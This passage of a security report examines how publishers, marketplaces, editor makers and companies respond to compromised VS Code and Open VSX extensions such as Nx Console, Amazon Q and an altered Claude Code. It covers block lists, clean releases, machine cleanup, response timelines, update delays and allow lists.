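| Unpublish the version | The publisher or the marketplace | Installed copies keep running |
| Block the extension and force its uninstallation | The editor's maker | Other programs that the extension installed |
| Release a clean version with a higher number | The publisher | The bad version, on machines that don't update automatically |
| Revoke the stolen credentials | The publisher, or the marketplace for its own publishing tokens | Malicious versions that are already public |
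| Publish an advisory | The publisher, the marketplace or the editor's maker | Users who never see it |
| Clean machines and replace their credentials | Users and employers | Data that the attacker has already copied |

### Unpublishing and revoking

The publisher can usually act first. A maintainer of Nx Console withdrew version 18.95.0 from Microsoft's marketplace within minutes of noticing it, but had to withdraw it separately from Open VSX. A publisher in a hurry also has to choose the right command. Song, the extension maker who clicked "Remove" instead of "Unpublish", lost the use of the extension's name. Cursor had to withdraw the altered copies of Claude Code because Anthropic had never published them and so could not withdraw them itself.

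Unpublishing a compromised version stops new installations but doesn't remove existing ones. Editors update to the highest available version, and after Nx Console 18.95.0 was unpublished, only lower-numbered versions remained. Editors that already had 18.95.0 therefore had no update to install until Nx released a clean version.

Revoking credentials is fourth in the table but at least as urgent as unpublishing, because an attacker who can still publish can upload another version. According to Hsu, Nx cut off the compromised contributor's access about 70 minutes after it withdrew the extension from Microsoft's marketplace, and started replacing other tokens nearly five hours after that. The attacker did not publish again in the meantime.

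*Stored XSS on Open VSX Registry Leading to Publisher Account Takeover* explains that a publishing token keeps working after its owner changes the password or logs out, so somebody has to revoke the token itself. After GlassWorm, the Eclipse Foundation removed the malicious extensions and revoked or replaced the tokens used to publish them.

### Block lists work on whole extensions

Microsoft has an additional option because it makes both the Marketplace and VS Code. When it removes an extension for malware, it also adds the extension to a block list that VS Code reads. According to Microsoft, this uninstalls existing copies and prevents new installations. Microsoft can also ban the publisher.

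Microsoft's block list covers malware, but Microsoft can also block an extension that depends on a library found to be vulnerable. It seems to do this sparingly, since the 2024 study of the marketplace found 2,620 published extensions with vulnerable libraries.

Microsoft describes blocking and uninstalling an extension, but doesn't mention doing so for single versions. A 2018 incident also suggests that removal applies to the whole extension. Attackers had slipped malicious code into a library used by event-stream, a popular npm package, and it went unnoticed for about two months. According to *Event-Stream Package Security Update* (Maetzel, 2018), Microsoft scanned every extension on the Marketplace and listed 36 that contained the code, giving their names without version numbers. VS Code uninstalled them automatically, which presumably removed any clean older versions too.

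Microsoft notified the makers of those extensions and promised to check each corrected version before letting users reinstall it. By June 2019 only four extensions were still blocked. Two of them were not on the first list, so Microsoft had kept finding affected extensions after its first scan.

Blocking by name is Microsoft's strongest tool, and it suits an extension that is malicious in every version. It works poorly when an honest publisher's popular extension has a compromised version, because it would also take the extension away from everyone who has a clean copy. Hsu's detailed timeline of the Nx Console incident includes no forced uninstallation, and Nx released its clean version under the same name, so Microsoft probably never blocked the extension. AWS asked its customers to remove the bad version of Amazon Q themselves.

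Open VSX has a partial equivalent, a public file that marks extensions as malicious or deprecated, according to a 2024 copy of the registry's project description on Ecosyste.ms. An editor can read such a file and act on it, but the registry cannot uninstall anything from a user's machine. SC Media's *77 malicious extensions found on Open VSX marketplace* reports that developers still had to delete their copies by hand after Open VSX removed the 77 counterfeits in August 2026.

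However, the registry can act on single versions. After Koi reported the flaw in the registry's nightly job, the registry deactivated 81 versions while it contacted their makers. For extensions that are obsolete rather than malicious, the Eclipse Foundation has added deprecation, which lets a publisher mark an extension as retired, stop new downloads if necessary, and point users to a replacement. Previously, the publisher could only delete the extension, and users received no notice.

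In October 2026, Cursor stopped distributing the altered Claude Code extension and gave users scripts to delete it, rather than relying on forced uninstallation. The scripts would have been largely unnecessary if the editor had already removed the extension everywhere.

### A clean release needs a higher number

Editors update only to higher version numbers, so the publisher replaces a bad version by releasing a clean one with a higher number. For Nx, version 18.100.0 replaced 18.95.0. For Claude Code, version 2.1.314 replaced the altered 2.1.313, as Root.cz's *Rozšíření Claude Code pro VSCode instalovalo SSH backdoor* reported. Restoring the genuine 2.1.313 to Cursor's cache would have protected new users, but editors that already had the altered copy would not have updated, because the version number was the same.

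Users can't assume that the latest version is clean. VPN Central's *Backdoored Open VSX extension used GitHub-hosted downloader to install RAT and stealer* relays Aikido's analysis of an extension called fast-draft, whose releases switched between clean and malicious. Version 0.10.88 was clean and 0.10.89 was malicious. Two later versions were also malicious, 0.10.111 was clean, and 0.10.112 was malicious. This pattern could arise if an attacker and the real publisher were both uploading, in which case each clean release would have looked like the end of the problem. A new version is a reliable fix only if the publisher has also removed the attacker's access.

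### Why removal is not cleanup

Uninstalling an extension does not remove other programs it has installed. The fake Moltbot assistant installed a remote-desktop program that was already set up to connect to the attacker, according to The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026). A forced uninstallation would leave that program in place, and antivirus software may ignore it because it is a legitimate product.

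The altered Claude Code also left programs behind. According to Help Net Security, its connection to the attacker's server kept running after the user closed the editor, tried to reconnect about once a minute, and was set to restart after a reboot. The malicious Nx Console version also installed a background program, and on Linux it tried to change the settings that control administrator rights.

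That is why Cursor warned that uninstalling might not be enough. It asked affected users to:

1. Run a short check for the login key that the attacker's code added.
2. Search security logs for other traces of the attack.
3. Disconnect affected machines from the network.
4. Remove the key and the background programs, and consider whether to rebuild the machine.
5. Replace credentials and end login sessions, working from a different, trusted computer.

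The fifth step is easy to get wrong because creating new credentials on the infected computer may expose them to the attacker. Hsu advised Nx users to replace their credentials and then consider a full rebuild, but didn't specify which computer to use. Cursor's advice is safer for anyone who has a second machine.

It can also be hard to know which credentials to replace. The altered Claude Code sent the attacker the names of up to 40 environment variables (settings that programs read, often including keys) that looked like secrets. It did not send their values, but Cursor still advised replacing the keys, because an attacker who had logged in could have read them later. The names would also have shown the attacker which machines were worth logging in to.

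The Nx malware copied the secrets themselves, so Hsu told users to replace every credential on the machine, along with any that the installed cloud and GitHub tools could have issued during the attack.

Cursor's first check counts a machine as unaffected if the attacker's key is missing, so it would miss a machine where the malicious code failed to add the key but other parts of it succeeded. The version number and installation time are a useful second check.

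Cursor advises rebuilding the whole system when nobody can show that a machine is clean, Mynavi News reports. One Cursor user reached the same conclusion without an official notice. In the forum thread *Flawed extension scanning*, the user wrote that Cursor had imported a malicious extension in place of one they used in VS Code. It was removed after hundreds of installations, but the user couldn't tell what it had taken and expected to have to wipe the disk and change "1000 passwords".

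Copies can also survive outside the editor. In its coverage of the 77 counterfeits, TechRepublic advised teams to list the extensions and versions on each machine, then inspect project settings and the prebuilt images they use to set up new machines. If an image contains a malicious extension, every machine started from that image will contain it too. Malicious packages also sometimes stay on a company's own mirror after the public marketplace has removed them, according to Checkmarx's *How we take down malicious Visual Studio Code extensions*.

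### How long each response took

| Compromised version | Exposure window | Who noticed | Clean release | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84.0, July 2025 | About 31 hours, until the replacement | Outside security researchers, according to AWS | About 31 hours after the bad release | Just over six days after the bad release |
| Nx Console 18.95.0 on Microsoft's marketplace, May 2026 | About 18 minutes | An Nx maintainer, from an automatic email | 18.100.0; Hsu gives no time | About four and a half hours after the upload |
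| Nx Console 18.95.0 on Open VSX, May 2026 | About 36 minutes | The same maintainer, checking afterwards | As above | As above |
| Altered Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | About 11 hours | Unclear; Cursor and the security firm Phorion both reported it | 2.1.314; exact time unclear | The same day |

Most of the difference in exposure comes from how soon somebody noticed. Nx Console was withdrawn 11 minutes after the email. Malicious extensions that few people use can stay up much longer. Checkmarx found one that had been on Microsoft's marketplace since May 2024 and reported it on 25 September 2025. Microsoft removed it the next day. It had collected only about 15 installations in sixteen months, whereas Nx Console probably reached hundreds or thousands of developers in minutes. Datadog Security Labs listed another malicious extension that stayed up for five days in April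 2025.

A fast notice can be wrong about who is affected. Nx's first advisory gave the exposure window as 11 minutes, starting when the maintainer received the email, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026). The true window began six minutes earlier on Microsoft's marketplace and ended 22 minutes later on Open VSX. The advisory also referred to a "few users". Nx corrected the scale late on 20 May, more than two days after the first notice. Someone who had read only that notice could have wrongly concluded they were unaffected.

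This is still better than waiting for certainty, as AWS's customers had to do. Publishers could reduce the harm by giving a wide window at first and narrowing it later.

### Reports that Microsoft passed over

Microsoft usually replies to reports within a business day, but it doesn't always remove the reported extension that quickly. It initially left up the ransomware-like extension that John Tuckner reported in November 2025, even though the package contained the tools and keys to undo the encryption, according to TechRadar. Leaving those files in the package suggests a careless author, but it doesn't explain why a reviewer would miss an extension whose own description revealed what it did.

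Outcomes varied in other cases. Checkmarx's report led to a removal in a day. The two AI assistants that copied users' files were still downloadable when The Hacker News' *Malicious VS Code AI Extensions with 1.5 Million Installs* (2026) covered them. Bloom's report on missing extensions in packs, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, also needed a second attempt. These cases are few and were chosen by the people who reported them, so they don't show how often Microsoft mishandles a report.

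### Material Theme and mistaken removals

Acting on every alarm would cause harm too, as Microsoft found with Material Theme. On 26 February 2025 it removed the colour theme and its companion icon set after researchers Amit Assaraf and Itay Kruk flagged them. Microsoft also banned the publisher and took down all of its extensions, which had about 13.2 million installations in total, according to SC Media. VS Code uninstalled the theme automatically, although some users complained that they could not remove it completely.

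The theme's author, Mattia Astorino, called the suspicions unfounded and blamed an outdated library for the suspicious-looking code. TechRadar's *VSCode extensions pulled over security risks* reported Astorino's complaint that Microsoft had not consulted the developer before acting. In March 2025 Microsoft reversed the decision, restored the publisher's account and apologized for flagging it by mistake.

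By then, the UAE Cyber Security Council had issued an advisory that stated as fact that researchers had identified malicious code in the two extensions, and it named the author. A correction by Microsoft doesn't withdraw warnings that other organizations have published.

Microsoft's June 2025 account of how it removes extensions describes a manual review to catch false alarms but no formal appeal. Astorino had protested by opening a public issue in the marketplace's GitHub repository, which may work better for the maker of a theme with millions of users than for someone unknown. Publishers in the 2018 incident had a clearer way to get their extensions restored, because they knew they had to send Microsoft a corrected version to check.

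Microsoft asked publishers to avoid obfuscated code, particularly in themes and icons, because it raises suspicion and slows reviews. This advice closely fits the Material Theme case. It would help honest publishers avoid a false alarm, but would not help one who is already banned.

### Update delays

An update delay reduces the number of machines that need cleaning, because a version withdrawn during the delay never reaches most users. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to set VS Code's update delay for a whole company and turn automatic extension updates on or off, according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.125* (2026).

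These settings are separate from those for the editor itself. Microsoft's *Manage updates in enterprise environments* tells administrators to manage extension updates separately, so a company that has frozen its version of VS Code may still receive new extension versions every day.

VS Code's delay also applies only to automatic updates. A developer who installs an extension for the first time gets the newest version immediately, even if an attacker uploaded it five minutes earlier. A user in the thread *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)* noted that a request for a similar delay on installations was still open. Cursor's delay covers both installations and updates.

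#### How many machines a short window reaches

VS Code and its forks check for updates periodically, so a malicious version reaches only the installations that check while it is public. If each editor checks every T hours and users' checks are spread evenly over time, a version that is public for w hours reaches about w/T of the active installations that update automatically, or all of them if w is longer than T.

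Microsoft's documentation on extension security does not give the interval, so the following figures assume that T is 24 hours:

- **Nx Console on Microsoft's marketplace:** The version was public for 18 minutes, or 0.3 hours. 0.3 / 24 = 0.0125, so about 1.25% of active installations would have received it. With a check every 12 hours the share would double to 2.5%.
- **Amazon Q:** The bad version was the newest one for about 31.5 hours, which is longer than 24, so it would have reached every active installation that updated automatically.

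If the estimated 1.25% of Nx Console's 2.2 million installations had received the compromised version, that would be 27,500, far more than the roughly 6,000 starts that Nx recorded. But the marketplace total probably includes many computers that no longer run the extension. The two figures would agree if about 480,000 installations were active (6,000 / 0.0125). The comparison is rough because Nx counted starts, not machines, and its count may include users of Cursor and other forks.

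Even spacing of update checks is also an assumption. If editors check soon after they start, a release at the beginning of the working day would reach more people than one at night. The Nx Console upload came at 8:30 a.m. US Eastern time on a Monday.

With an update delay of d hours, the share falls to about (w − d)/T, or to zero if the version is withdrawn before the delay ends. A two-hour delay would have reduced the Nx Console figure to zero for automatic updates. For Amazon Q, the same delay would have left 29.5 hours, still enough to reach every installation. A 24-hour delay would have left 7.5 hours, enough to reach about 31% of installations, and a 48-hour delay would have left none, provided that Amazon had found the problem just as quickly.

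#### What a delay costs

A delay protects people only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime. If discovery depends on users noticing something odd, and nearly all users wait a week to install the new version, the discovery may come a week later. Nx Console is a reassuring example because the warning came from an email to the publisher and did not require a victim.

One proposal in the Reddit discussion covered by InfoQ was a staged rollout, in which 5% of users receive an update immediately, another 10% a couple of hours later, and the rest over several days. If VS Code had done this in May, the malicious version of Nx Console might have started about 300 times instead of 6,000. A staged rollout would still leave some early users who might notice a problem, but they would carry the risk for everyone else, and the marketplace would have to decide who they are.

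A delay also postpones security fixes, including the clean replacement for a compromised version. Swif, which sells device-management software, recommends the two-hour setting for most organizations and warns that a longer one may hold back important updates. Under a seven-day delay, someone who installed the compromised version by hand could keep it for another week unless they also update by hand. This is a good reason for advisories to tell users to click the update button at once.

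Companies that delay updates can allow exceptions. A security practitioner quoted by InfoQ had worked in places that were always between a week and a month behind, except for patches to specific vulnerabilities. Someone has to read advisories and approve those exceptions, so this suits large organizations better than individual developers.

A patient attacker can outlast any delay. InfoQ described a case in which somebody bought more than 30 WordPress plugins and waited eight months before activating the code hidden in them. There is also no good evidence yet of how well VS Code's new delay works. WinBuzzer's *VS Code 1.123 Turns AI Sessions Into Project Memory* (2026) pointed out that nobody had shown how often it would catch a bad release or slow down an urgent fix. GitHub's summary of the month's changes (2026) called the delay a safety buffer for teams, which is fair for attacks that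 are caught early.

### Company allow lists

An allow list is stricter than a delay, because VS Code blocks every extension that the company has not listed. Microsoft's *Manage extensions in enterprise environments* explains that administrators can allow or block a whole publisher, one extension, or particular versions of it. By default, VS Code allows all extensions.

A company protects itself best against a compromised update by allowing only particular versions of an extension. If it has approved only version 1.0.0 of an assistant, an attacker's version 1.0.1 will not run on its machines. If an approved version later proves malicious, the company can block it, and VS Code will disable it where it is already installed. Administrators can therefore block a single version, whereas Microsoft does not say that its own block list can do this. Disabling an extension does not remove other programs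 it has installed, so the cleanup steps still apply.

Approving individual versions takes administrative work. Microsoft doesn't support version ranges, so an administrator has to list each approved version separately, and AI assistants are updated often. Approving a whole publisher takes far less work, but it would have let the malicious version of Nx Console through, because the attacker published it under the real publisher's name. If the policy contains a syntax error, VS Code ignores the list, and Microsoft advises testing the policy on one machine before applying it to all of them.

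An allow list identifies a package by its name and version number, and does not check where it came from when someone installs it from a file. It would have been little help against the altered Claude Code extension, which had the same name and version number as the genuine one. If Cursor applied the same rules, a team that had approved version 2.1.313 would have accepted either copy.

A company can also control the source of its extensions by running a private marketplace. Microsoft's version can pass on selected extensions from the public Marketplace or store copies on the customer's own servers. It requires VS Code 1.99 or later and a paid GitHub business subscription, and it does not work with VS Code in a web browser. Stored copies protect developers from sudden changes in the public Marketplace, but when a malicious version is withdrawn there, the customer has to delete its own copy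 too.
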